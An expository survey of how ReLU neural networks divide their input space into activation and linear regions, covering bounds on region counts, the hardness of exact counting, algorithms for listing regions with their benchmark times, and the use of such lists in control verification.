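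Grigsby and Lindsey prove that if the network is *transversal*, the full-dimensional pieces are exactly the closures of the activation regions, and the rest of the complex is exactly the union of the bent hyperplanes. They also require each layer to be *generic*. A layer with n inputs is generic if any p of its neurons' hyperplanes meet in a set of dimension n − p, or not at all if p exceeds n. This excludes neurons with all-zero weights, parallel hyperplanes and, in the plane, three lines through one point. The exclusive-or network is not generic, because its two kink lines are parallel.

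Transversality concerns how a later neuron's zero set meets the pieces made by earlier layers. If g₂ had a bias of 0 instead of −8, its preactivation would be zero wherever h₁ and h₂ are both off, so its "bent line" would include a two-dimensional wedge. According to *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024), the two conditions are meant to ensure that the bent hyperplanes have one dimension less than the input space.

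Grigsby and Lindsey show that almost all networks of a given architecture satisfy both conditions, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy them with probability 1. This doesn't cover constrained weights. Pruning that sets all of a neuron's incoming weights to zero violates the conditions, and so does leaving out the biases in a layer with more neurons than inputs.

Gaines and Bi make similar assumptions, and summarise one as saying that sections of bent hyperplanes are never parallel. This condition makes sense for the hyperplanes of one layer in that layer's own input space, but it can't apply to the network's whole input space. Where h₂ is the only first-layer neuron that is on, the zero sets of g₁ and g₂ are x₁ − x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 4. They have to be parallel because both neurons receive only the output of h₂.

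In general position, a corner, side or region of dimension k has exactly d − k zeros in its sign sequence, where d is the number of inputs. A facet has one zero, and changing it to 1 or −1 gives the sequences of the two regions on either side. Each facet of a region therefore leads to a different neighbour, and a program can use this to move from region to region.

Gaines and Bi also use sign sequences to bound the number of facets. Since each facet belongs to two regions, the average number per region is twice the number of facets divided by the number of regions. They remove neurons one at a time, starting from the last layer, and prove by induction that this average is at most 2d, whatever the network's width and depth. In the example network, the average is 28/10 = 2.8, and the limit is 4. For the network with 784 inputs and 2,048 hidden neurons, the limit is 1,568, so on average at least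 480 of a region's 2,048 inequalities are redundant.

In the paper's experiments with trained networks, the average approached the limit quickly as the networks grew, and regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than the others. The theorem's average counts every region equally, however small, so it doesn't limit the number of facets on the region containing any particular input.

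### Activation regions and linear regions

Two activation regions that share a side can have the same affine map. In the triangle described above, g₁ and g₂ are both off, so the output is the final bias, −4. On the other side of x₁ + x₂ = 1, h₁ is off as well, but for x₁ − x₂ between 2 and 4 the output is still −4, because g₁ and g₂, which receive h₁'s output, are both off. No other two regions have the same map, so the network's ten activation regions make nine *linear regions*. A linear region is a largest connected open set on which the network computes one affine function.

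Other authors use the term differently. Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. The table gives the counts for a small network from their paper and for the example network.

| Name | What counts as one region | Their network | Example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern | 7 | 10 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension | 5 | 10 |
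| Convex region | A full-dimensional polytope in a complex that has as few of them as possible, with the function affine on each | 4 | 9 |
| Open connected region | A largest connected open set on which the function is affine | 3 | 9 |
| Closed connected region | A largest connected closed set of full dimension on which it is affine | 3 | 9 |
| Affine region | A largest set of full dimension on which it is affine, connected or not | 3 | 9 |

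The first two definitions depend on the network's weights, and the other four depend only on the function it computes. For any network, the counts never increase from one row to the next, and Stargalla and colleagues give examples where each step strictly decreases the count.

The network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). Its output is 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, −x where 0 < x < y, and −y everywhere else. Two of its seven activation patterns occur only on the left and right halves of the x-axis, which leaves five proper activation regions. Three of those five compute −y, and together they fill an angle of 225° at the origin. One convex set can't cover that angle but two can, so there are four convex regions. The last three definitions don't require convexity and count three regions, one for each affine function.

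The last three definitions give different counts for some other functions. Stargalla and colleagues mention max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y), which is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These quadrants are two open connected regions but one closed connected region. A function of one input that is zero below 0, rises and falls between 0 and 2, and is zero above 2 has two closed connected regions where it equals zero, but they form a single affine region.

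Closed connected regions can also have odd shapes. For example, max(−y, min(0, −x)) is zero along the positive x-axis because −y is zero there. The closed region for the function 0 therefore includes this half-line, even though the half-line lies in the interior of the region for −y.

Stargalla and colleagues trace mistakes in earlier papers to such details. A 2022 lemma by Chen and colleagues implies that two closed connected regions can meet only on their boundaries, but the half-line is a counterexample. Zanotti was the first to notice this error. The lemma's claim does hold for open connected regions. Wang's 2022 algorithm merges the closures of activation regions that touch and have the same affine function. It doesn't always produce the closed connected regions it is meant to find, because a thin extension may cover only part of an activation region. The algorithm would count open connected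 regions correctly if it merged two full-dimensional regions only when they share a facet.

Zanotti's own paper has a smaller error, the claim that no piece can be enlarged in a collection with the fewest possible open connected pieces. For an affine function on the plane, the plane without one point is such a collection, with just one piece, and adding the missing point enlarges that piece.

These errors are easy to fix. The larger practical problem is that counts from papers that use different definitions can't be compared directly. Stargalla and colleagues don't recommend one definition for every purpose, but they ask researchers to state which one they use and why. Exact counting is intractable in general under all six definitions.

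### Which sets of patterns can occur?

In a ReLU network without biases, the regions are cones, because multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any preactivation. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) studies which activation patterns occur on the full-dimensional regions of such networks.

For one hidden layer, their proof uses Gordan's theorem. Suppose the layer has no biases and no neuron has all-zero weights. For a given pattern, the proof reverses the signs of the weights of the neurons that should be off. The pattern occurs on a full-dimensional region unless some combination of the resulting weight vectors, with nonnegative coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. For example, the vectors (0, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) add up to zero. Their preactivations then always add up to zero too, so they can't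 all be positive or all be negative. The patterns 111 and 000 therefore don't occur on any full-dimensional region, but the other six do.

With the vectors (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), the second is the sum of the other two, so now 111 and 000 occur, but 101 and 010 don't. These are the only two possibilities for three neurons and two inputs, up to renumbering the neurons, if all the vectors are nonzero and no two are parallel. Finkel and colleagues give a formula for any number of neurons. For ten neurons, it gives 34 possible sets of patterns. Each contains 20 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns, since ten lines through the origin cut the plane into 20 regions.

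A small change in the weights can add patterns to the set. With three inputs and the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the third neuron must be on if the first two are, so 110 can't occur. Changing the last vector to (1, 1, ε), for any nonzero ε, makes 110 and 001 possible. Finkel and colleagues prove that for one hidden layer of m neurons and d inputs, the set of patterns stays the same under all sufficiently small changes to the weights exactly when every set of min(m, d) weight vectors is linearly independent. For deeper networks, they prove that the set of patterns is stable for almost all choices of weights.

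Even so, these patterns may not determine how the regions of a deep network fit together. Finkel and colleagues construct a network with three inputs, a layer of four neurons and a layer of one. A tiny change in one of its weights preserves every full-dimensional pattern but removes a sign sequence that occurred along a single ray. This can't happen with one hidden layer, because the patterns determine the whole complex. It is still only a conjecture that the complex of a deep network is stable for almost all weights.

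## How many regions does a network have?

The example network has four hidden neurons, so it has sixteen conceivable activation patterns, but only ten occur. When h₁ and h₂ are both off, g₁ is always on and g₂ is always off, which rules out 0000, 0001 and 0011. When only h₁ is on, the preactivation of g₁ is h₁ + 2, which is positive, so 1000 and 1001 cannot occur. The pattern 0111 would require x₁ − x₂ to be both below 2 and above 4. For one hidden layer in general position, the numbers of neurons and inputs determine the number of regions exactly. In deeper networks, the number also depends on the weights, and the maximum is far higher than random or trained networks usually reach.

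### One hidden layer

A layer of n neurons with d inputs cuts the input space along n hyperplanes. If these are in general position, the number of regions is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, a triangle and six unbounded pieces around it. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take the formula from Zaslavsky's work of 1975, which also shows that any other arrangement of n hyperplanes has fewer regions.

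We can derive the formula by adding the hyperplanes one at a time. The new hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d − 1, and the n − 1 old ones cut it into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two, so

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

For example, two crossing lines make four regions. A third line that crosses them at two different points is divided into three pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the total is 4 + 3 = 7. The sum of binomial coefficients satisfies the same recursion.

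The sum is 2ⁿ when there are no more neurons than inputs, so every pattern occurs, but it grows much more slowly, roughly like nᵈ/d!, when there are many more neurons than inputs. Sixteen neurons with four inputs have 65,536 conceivable patterns but only 2,517 regions. Gaines and Bi found 2,517 regions in each network of this shape that they trained. Training moves the hyperplanes of a single layer, but it doesn't change the number of regions unless the hyperplanes leave general position.

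### Folding

Depth can multiply the number of regions because a layer can map many parts of the input space onto the same set. Two neurons can compute the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which folds the line at zero. Folding both coordinates of the plane this way maps all four quadrants onto one. Any boundary that later layers create inside that quadrant then appears four times in the original plane, like a cut through a sheet of paper folded twice.

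The function h(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) from the first section folds the interval from 0 to 1 and stretches each half over the whole interval. Composing k copies of h gives 2ᵏ pieces on that interval with 2k neurons. Ten copies give 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, while a single layer of 20 neurons can make at most 21.

Montúfar and colleagues extend this to more folds and more inputs. If p neurons all read the same coordinate x, the next layer can combine their outputs into the zigzag

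ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − …,

which maps each of the intervals [0, 1], …, [p − 1, p] onto [0, 1]. (These weights follow the proof in the paper's appendix. The weights printed in its main text put the kinks at multiples of ½ instead.) A layer of n neurons can give each of the d inputs its own group of p = ⌊n/d⌋ neurons, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It then folds a grid of pᵈ cubes onto a single cube. Every layer but the last folds that cube again, and the last layer cuts it along hyperplanes in general position. For L hidden layers with n₁, …, n_L neurons, none narrower than d, some choice of weights therefore gives at least

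⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ · R(n_L, d)

regions. An earlier bound by Pascanu and colleagues, from 2013, had the factors ⌊n/d⌋ without the power d.

An upper bound follows from the way each layer subdivides the regions of the layers before it. Within one of those regions, every neuron in the next layer has an affine preactivation. The next layer, with n neurons, can therefore cut the region into at most R(n, d) pieces, and the whole network has at most

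R(n₁, d) · R(n₂, d) · … · R(n_L, d)

full-dimensional activation regions. For the example network, this is 4 · 4 = 16. For four hidden layers of 16 neurons and two inputs, the upper bound is about 352 million and the folding construction reaches about 36 million. A single layer with the same 64 neurons has at most 2,081 regions.

The folding weights don't have to be exact. Each region has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights can't remove any of them, as Montúfar and colleagues point out. Random weights therefore have a positive chance of producing a count this high, though it may be extremely small.

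### Counts in random and trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bounded the average number of regions instead of the maximum. For a network with N hidden neurons and random weights and biases, such as those at the start of training, the expected number of activation regions grows no faster than Nᵈ, however many layers the neurons form. The count for a single layer grows at the same rate, so depth brings no exponential gain on average. The result depends on assumptions about the distribution of the weights and biases, because a distribution concentrated around the folding weights would give a huge average count. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, call the required conditions reasonable.

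The theorem is about random networks, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Hanin and Rolnick argue that the bound should still hold approximately during training. In their experiments, the number of regions stayed far below the maximum throughout, even on tasks where more regions would have helped.

Gaines and Bi trained small networks to tell apart three clusters of points drawn from normal distributions, then listed every region of each network. They used five new datasets for each combination of width, depth and number of inputs. As a separate check, the table compares the exact region counts for their largest networks, which have four hidden layers of 16 neurons, with the two formulas above.

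| Inputs | Attainable by folding | Single layer of 64 neurons | Mean count in the trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 million | 2,081 | 2,128 |
| 3 | 1.4 billion | 43,745 | 54,900 |
| 4 | 42 billion | 679,121 | 624,000 |
| 5 | 99 billion | 8,303,633 | 5.03 million |

The trained networks have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons, and thousands of times fewer than the folding construction. In a single layer, any d hyperplanes in general position meet at exactly one point. Folding makes the same d bent hyperplanes meet at many points, which seems to be uncommon in these networks. But separating three clusters doesn't require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick's harder tasks are better evidence that training rarely finds weights that fold the input space this way, even when they would help.

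The bound on the average number of regions is useful only when the network has few inputs. With 2,048 neurons and 784 inputs, Nᵈ is 2⁸⁶²⁴, far more than the 2²⁰⁴⁸ conceivable activation patterns. An image classifier of that size may have a huge number of regions and still be far below the bound.

### The density of regions near the data

A total count includes regions that no realistic input reaches. Patel and Montúfar instead measure how densely the boundaries between regions are packed around the data. They keep the trained weights fixed and add a little Gaussian noise to every bias, so that the measure doesn't depend on the exact position of each boundary. The density at an input x is the expected amount of boundary in a small ball around x, divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball shrinks. The network's *local complexity* is the average of this density over the data.

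For a network with a single input, write a neuron's preactivation as z(x) − b, so its kink is where z(x) = b, and let ρ be the probability density of the noisy b. The kink lies within a small distance ε of x if b lies within about ε|z′(x)| of z(x), which has probability of about 2ε|z′(x)|ρ(z(x)). Dividing by the interval's length, 2ε, gives the density of kinks at x, |z′(x)|ρ(z(x)). With more inputs, the length of the gradient of z replaces |z′(x)|. The local complexity is the sum of these terms over the neurons, averaged over the data and the noise. A neuron counts at x only if some path of active neurons connects it to the output, since otherwise its switching does not affect the output there.

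Steep neurons add more to the density than flat ones, even when the number of regions is the same. Patel and Montúfar prove that the local complexity gives an upper bound on the network's total variation over the data, a measure of how much its output changes there. They also show that networks whose hidden layers represent the data in few dimensions have lower local complexity.

Patel and Montúfar were partly motivated by an experiment by Humayun and colleagues (2024), which found that the number of regions near the data drops sharply late in training, while the network becomes more robust to adversarial perturbations. Patel and Montúfar see similar behavior in their own experiments. Their theory makes a link between fewer regions and robustness plausible, because an output that changes little around the data is harder to push across a decision boundary. But the bound is on an average, so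 it doesn't guarantee that any particular input is robust.

### Neighbours and distances between regions

The number of regions alone doesn't determine how they fit together. Gaines and Bi describe their arrangement with a graph that has one node for each region and an edge between any two regions that share a facet. The limit of 2d on the average number of neighbours equals the number of facets of a d-dimensional cube.

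The proof is an induction on the number of neurons. Let R be the number of regions and F the number of facets. The average number of neighbours is 2F/R, so we have to show that F ≤ dR. Start with a network that has R′ regions and F′ facets, and add a neuron to its last layer. Suppose the old regions divide the new bent hyperplane into r pieces, and that it cuts s of the old facets in two. Each of the r pieces splits a region and is itself a new facet, so

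R = R′ + r and F = F′ + r + s.

By the induction hypothesis, F′ ≤ dR′. The bent hyperplane is itself a complex of one dimension less, with r pieces that meet along s shared sides, so the same statement in dimension d − 1 gives s ≤ (d − 1)r. Together,

F ≤ dR′ + r + (d − 1)r = d(R′ + r) = dR.

Without g₂, the example network has 6 regions and 7 sides. The bent hyperplane of g₂ has 4 pieces and cuts 3 of the old sides, which gives 6 + 4 = 10 regions and 7 + 4 + 3 = 14 sides. The induction requires the weights to be in general position.

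Gaines and Bi also prove that every region has at least as many neighbours as the smaller of d and the number of first-layer neurons, and that each neuron added at the end of the network raises the average number of neighbours. For a single layer, this average tends to 2d as the layer gets wider. The trained networks in the table were close to that limit, with averages of 3.94, 5.91, 7.85 and 9.80 for two to five inputs, against limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10.

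The *diameter* of the graph is the largest number of facets that a shortest path between two regions has to cross. Gaines and Bi bound it by (m + 1) to the power of the number of hidden layers, where m is the width of the widest layer. A straight line from one region to another, shifted slightly if it would pass through a corner, crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so the m₁ neurons in that layer cut it into at most m₁ + 1 segments. On each segment, every second-layer preactivation is affine and changes sign at most once, so the second layer cuts the segment into at most m₂ + 1 shorter ones. The total number of segments is therefore at most (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)⋯, and the number of crossings is one less. For the example network, the bound is 3² = 9 and the actual diameter is 4. The regions with patterns 1011 and 0100, which differ in all four neurons, are one pair at that distance.

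This bound on the diameter doesn't depend on the number of inputs, although the number of regions grows exponentially as inputs are added. In the experiments, the largest networks had estimated diameters of 81, 82, 76 and 71 for two, three, four and five inputs, while the average number of regions rose from about 2,100 to 5 million. The bound for these networks is 17⁴ = 83,521, which is very loose. But Gaines and Bi give a family of networks with one input and two neurons per layer that have more than 2^ℓ regions for ℓ hidden layers. The regions of such a network lie along a line, so its diameter also grows exponentially with ℓ.

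Gaines and Bi compared regions that contain training points with regions that don't, in three networks trained on real data. One network predicted California house prices from 8 inputs, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The other two were the final layers of image classifiers. The one for handwritten digits (MNIST) had 5 inputs and three layers of 8 neurons, and the one for small photographs (CIFAR10) had 10 inputs and two layers of 64. In all three networks, regions with training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, although the average over all regions is at most 2d.

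Only the digit network had few enough regions to list completely. For the other two, Gaines and Bi stopped after 8 million regions and added the ones that contained any of 10,000 sampled data points. By Zaslavsky's formula, the housing network has about 1.5 trillion regions if its hyperplanes are in general position, so the search covered roughly five in a million, all reached from one starting region. The comparison doesn't depend on that sample, because the theorem shows that the true average is at most 16. Gaines and Bi can't yet fully explain why training puts data in regions with so many neighbours.

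### The difficulty of exact counting

For a single layer whose hyperplanes are in general position, Zaslavsky's formula gives the number of regions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that if the hyperplanes need not be in general position, exact counting is *#P-hard* under all six definitions of a region. A fast algorithm for it could therefore also count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists.

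The proof starts from the problem of counting the cells that a list of distinct hyperplanes wᵢ·x = 0 cuts space into. Linial showed in 1986 that this problem is #P-hard, using hyperplanes that encode a graph. Each edge between nodes u and v gives the hyperplane x_u = x_v, and each cell corresponds to a way of directing all the edges without creating a cycle. A triangle gives three planes in three-dimensional space, which form six cells because two of the eight ways to direct the edges create cycles. Three planes through the origin in general position would form eight.

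To turn this into a question about networks, Stargalla and colleagues pick a point x* that lies on none of the hyperplanes and reverse the sign of wᵢ wherever necessary to make wᵢ·x* positive. The network is

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

Every activation region of this network has full dimension. From any input where some preactivations are zero, a small step in the direction −x* makes those preactivations negative and doesn't change the signs of the others, so the activation pattern stays the same. The activation regions therefore correspond one to one with the cells.

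Finally, no two cells have the same affine function. The gradient on a cell is the sum of the vectors wᵢ of its active neurons. If two cells had the same gradient, then after removing the neurons active on both, the vectors active only on the first cell would have the same sum as those active only on the second. But for an input y inside the first cell, the vectors in the first group have positive dot products with y and those in the second have negative ones, so the sums can't be equal. All six definitions therefore give the same number, and any method for counting the regions also counts the cells.

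Under four of the six definitions, it is hard to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region. Under these four, the question is whether the network computes anything other than a single affine function. For one hidden layer, a program can answer quickly by grouping the neurons that share a hyperplane and checking whether their kinks cancel. For two, Stargalla and colleagues prove that the question is *NP-complete*, as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Under the two definitions based on activation patterns, the question is trivial because the answer is yes whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight.

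Their proof builds a network with one input for each of the formula's d variables. The corners of the unit cube, where every input is 0 or 1, represent the possible assignments. The network computes

ReLU(1/(d + 1) − distance − penalties).

The distance is the sum of how far each input is from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Each clause of the formula adds a penalty that, at a corner, is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. At a satisfying corner, the output is 1/(d + 1). Around any other corner, at least one penalty is large enough to keep the output at zero, and far from all the corners, the distance is. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the network is zero everywhere and has one region. Checking whether two networks compute the same function is therefore also intractable in general, even if both have the same number of hidden layers, for any number from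 two up.

Approximating the number of regions can also be hard under these four definitions. For three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues modify the network so that it has one region if the formula can't be satisfied and at least 2ᵈ + 1 if it can. A fast algorithm that always came within a factor smaller than 2ᵈ + 1 of the true count could therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied. With 30 inputs, that factor is over a billion. They prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers. For one hidden layer, it is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can get within a reasonable factor.

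All of these are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs have carefully chosen weights. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for networks trained by gradient descent, since these seem to have fewer regions.

Activation regions and affine regions can both be counted in polynomial space, though the methods described here take exponential time. To count activation regions, an algorithm can go through all 2ᴺ patterns, check with linear programs whether each one occurs, and keep only a running total. Affine regions, which group together all inputs with the same affine function, are harder to count because a list of the functions already found could become exponentially long. Stargalla and colleagues avoid storing this list by going through every affine function whose coefficients are short enough to come from the network, and searching the patterns for one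 that produces it. For convex regions, it is unclear whether any finite algorithm exists, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the space into convex pieces.

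## How can the regions be listed, and what has listing them proved?

A program can list a network's regions by starting in one region and crossing facets into neighboring ones until it finds no new regions. Each region has its own inequalities and its own affine map, so a question about the whole network becomes a series of questions about affine functions on polytopes. Control engineers have used such lists to prove that certain systems return to rest or stay out of dangerous states. Most of these proofs are for networks with ten inputs or fewer, because the number of regions grows so quickly.

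### Searching from neighbour to neighbour

The search needs a convex domain, such as a box, and one input inside it. It records the activation patterns it has found and queues those it hasn't examined yet.

1. Run the network on the starting input, and put its activation pattern in the record and the queue.
2. Take the next pattern from the queue. Compute its masks, its local affine map and the inequality for each hidden neuron, and add the inequalities that define the domain.
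3. Test each inequality for redundancy with a linear program. The ones that remain are the facets.
4. For each facet that isn't on the edge of the domain, switch the neuron it belongs to. This gives the pattern of the region on the other side.
5. Add each pattern that isn't in the record to both the record and the queue.
6. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the example network, the region containing (3, 2) has the pattern 1110. Each of its four inequalities defines a facet, so the first pass finds four neighbours. The table lists the passes that find new regions.

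| Region examined | Neurons with a facet | New patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | h₁, h₂, g₁, g₂ | 0110, 1010, 1100, 1111 |
| 0110 | h₁, h₂, g₁ | 0010, 0100 |
| 1010 | h₁, h₂, g₂ | 1011 |
| 1100 | h₁, g₁, g₂ | 1101 |
| 0100 | h₁, g₁, g₂ | 0101 |

The other five regions add no new regions to the list, so the search stops after finding all ten. Step 2 has to recompute the inequalities each time because switching one neuron on or off changes the formulas of the neurons after it.

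The search finds every region. Because the domain is convex, a line segment from the starting region to any other region stays inside it. As in the bound on the diameter, shifting the segment slightly keeps it away from places where borders meet. The segment then crosses one facet at a time, so the search can follow it from region to region. Wei and colleagues prove this for the pieces into which one layer cuts a convex region, and the same argument works for the whole network.

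*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) uses this search to analyse control systems. The method was developed from an earlier conference paper, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020). The example network, a random one with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, has 166 regions. RPM completes one region at a time, so it can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe one, and an interrupted run still leaves a usable partial list. It can also move finished regions to external storage and keep only their activation patterns in memory.

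Step 4 assumes that only one neuron switches at each facet. If two neurons have the same hyperplane, both may switch there, and changing just one gives a pattern that no full-dimensional region has. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports that RPM returns incorrect results for some networks that are not in general position. Its search switches all the neurons in a layer that share the facet's hyperplane, then checks that the new region has an interior.

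### The cost of one region

In every region, the search has to test each hidden neuron for redundancy by solving a linear program. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, includes networks with 300 hidden neurons. Yarbrough and colleagues find 39,835 regions in their test domain for one of them, so a plain search would solve about 12 million linear programs. A quick preliminary test can reduce this number. If a box encloses the region and a neuron's hyperplane misses the box, that hyperplane can't form a facet of the region.

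Hyperlyve finds all the facets of a region at once. It first solves one linear program to find the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region. Taking that centre as the origin, it writes each inequality as a·x ≤ b with b positive, and represents it by the point a/b. The corners of the convex hull of these points correspond to the facets. Quickhull, a standard program, computes the hull and yields the region's vertices. For m inequalities and p inputs, the amount of computation can grow like m to the power ⌊p/2⌋, so the method works best with few inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues expect finding facets with linear programs to become the better choice as p increases.

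### Subdividing by layers or by edges

AffineLens, the method of Wei and colleagues, works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with the whole domain and uses linear programs to find which first-layer neurons' hyperplanes cut it. A neighbour search then lists the resulting pieces, and each piece becomes a domain for the next layer. In the example network, the first layer makes four pieces. The second layer does not cut the piece where h₁ and h₂ are both off, but it cuts the other three into two, three and four pieces, for a total of ten.

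A neuron that doesn't cut a piece need not be checked again within that piece, which reduces the number of linear programs. AffineLens returns each region's inequalities and a point inside the region. Wei and colleagues list 2,149,855 regions for a trained layer of 64 neurons with five inputs, on the box where every input lies between −1 and 1. Zaslavsky's formula gives 8,303,633 for the whole space, so about a quarter of that number meet the box. Their largest deep example, with four inputs and four layers of 32 neurons, has 2,294,901 regions. They give no running times, but acknowledge that solving so many linear programs takes a lot of computation.

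A layer-by-layer method that finishes all of one layer before starting the next produces no usable result until the end, which is Vincent and Schwager's objection to layer-by-layer methods in general. But such a method can instead follow a single piece down to the last layer before returning to the others, as Hyperlyve does. Because pieces from different parents never overlap, Hyperlyve can also process them on separate processors without a shared record of the patterns found. Its completeness proof doesn't address the possibility that a whole group of adjoining regions is missing, but the line-segment argument rules this out.

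Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, points out that region-based methods repeat work. In d dimensions, an edge away from the domain's boundary normally belongs to 2ᵈ⁻¹ regions. When a new neuron's bent hyperplane cuts the edge, a method that treats each region separately computes the same new vertex 2ᵈ⁻¹ times. Berzins keeps only the vertices and edges. For each neuron in turn, the method has five steps:

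1. Evaluate the network at every vertex.
2. Record the sign of the neuron's preactivation there.
3. Find the edges whose two ends have opposite signs.
4. Place a new vertex where the preactivation is zero, and split the edge in two.
5. Join new vertices that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

Because the preactivation is affine along each edge, step 4 is a linear interpolation. In the example network, if an edge runs along x₁ = x₂ from (0.5, 0.5) to the boundary of the domain at (6, 6), the preactivation of g₂ goes from −8 to 3 and reaches zero 8/11 of the way along, at (4.5, 4.5). The same calculation on the edge from (1.5, −0.5) to (6, −0.5), with end values of −4 and 9.5, gives (17/6, −0.5). The segment joining these two points is the side of the quadrilateral around (3, 2) where g₂ switches.

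The sign sequences are enough to rebuild the rest of the complex. Changing one of an edge's zeros to 1 or −1 gives a two-dimensional face that contains the edge. Repeating this gives the three-dimensional cells and eventually the regions. All the steps are standard operations on large arrays, so they run well on a graphics processor. Berzins reports processing millions of cells in seconds on a consumer machine, but considers more than eight inputs impractical even for small networks. The method assumes general position. It mainly outputs vertices and edges, while the tests in Hyperlyve also need each region's inequalities.

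Berzins also describes an older count by Serra and colleagues that shows how badly listing scales with the number of inputs. They used a mixed-integer linear program to count the regions of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and just 22 hidden neurons. It took tens of hours on a server to count on the order of 10⁷ regions. (This can only be a rough figure for the hidden neurons, since 22 switches have at most 4.2 million combinations.)

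### Lines and planes

For a network with many inputs, we can still list the regions that meet a line or a plane. Let p be an input and let u and v be two directions. Then f(p + su + tv) is a ReLU network with two inputs, s and t. Its first-layer weights are W₁u and W₁v, its first-layer biases are W₁p + b₁, and its later layers are unchanged. A single layer of 2,048 neurons cuts this plane into at most about 2.1 million regions, however many inputs the original network has.

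SplineCam (Humayun et al., 2023) computes such two-dimensional slices exactly, mainly to draw the regions and decision boundaries. SyReNN (Sotoudeh and Thakur) computes the exact restriction of a network to a line or a plane. On a line, it lists the points where the network has a kink and gives the affine function between each pair of neighbouring points.

For the example network on the line x₂ = 2, with x₁ from 0 to 6, we start with the two endpoints. The neuron h₁ stays on, and h₂ switches at x₁ = 2. The second layer's preactivations are affine on the two resulting intervals, so their values at the ends of each interval determine their zeros. Only g₂ has a zero, at x₁ = 11/3. The output is x₁ − 1 up to x₁ = 2, then 1 up to x₁ = 11/3, and 12 − 3x₁ after that. The predicted class is positive exactly when x₁ is between 1 and 4.

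Such a result is useful when the question is about a line, such as the effect of gradually brightening an image. It proves nothing about inputs outside the slice. Wei and colleagues also use two-dimensional views to compare image classifiers, choosing two input coordinates at random. In convolutional networks, the borders looked more regular than in fully connected ones and often resembled a grid, but Wei and colleagues offer this only as a qualitative observation.

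### Measured running times

Yarbrough and colleagues compare Hyperlyve's search with RPM and Relucent, the program by Gaines and Bi. They say they know of no other tools that return the exact inequalities of every region. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
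| Lorenz Lyapunov function | 3 | 8,222 | incorrect | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny (a 3D shape) | 3 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| Epidemic Lyapunov function | 6 | 284 | incorrect | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander controller | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin controller | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

The abstract claims that Hyperlyve is more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. The measured times support that figure only against Relucent on the ACAS Xu network. On the same network, Hyperlyve is about 44 times as fast as RPM. On the three networks with fewer than a thousand regions, one of the other programs is faster. Hyperlyve takes 4.6 seconds on each of these, which suggests a fixed overhead. The tests ran on a 64-core processor, so some of Hyperlyve's advantage on larger networks probably comes from running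 in parallel.

The two controllers with eight inputs have very different numbers of regions, and Hyperlyve takes about 200 times as long on the one with more regions. The number of regions in the chosen domain is therefore a better guide to the running time than the number of inputs. Vincent and Schwager know of no method that estimates that number accurately without listing the regions.

### Lyapunov functions

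Many control problems concern a system whose state x, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, changes at a rate ẋ = f(x). An equilibrium, here placed at x = 0, is *asymptotically stable* if states that start near it stay near it and converge to it. To prove this, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive at every other state, and decreasing along every path the system can follow. The energy of a pendulum with friction plays a similar role. No general method finds Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems, so researchers train neural networks as candidates. Training enforces the conditions only at sample states, but a proof must also cover all the states between them.

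If V is a ReLU network, its formula on one region is v·x + α, with a constant gradient v. This simplifies both conditions.

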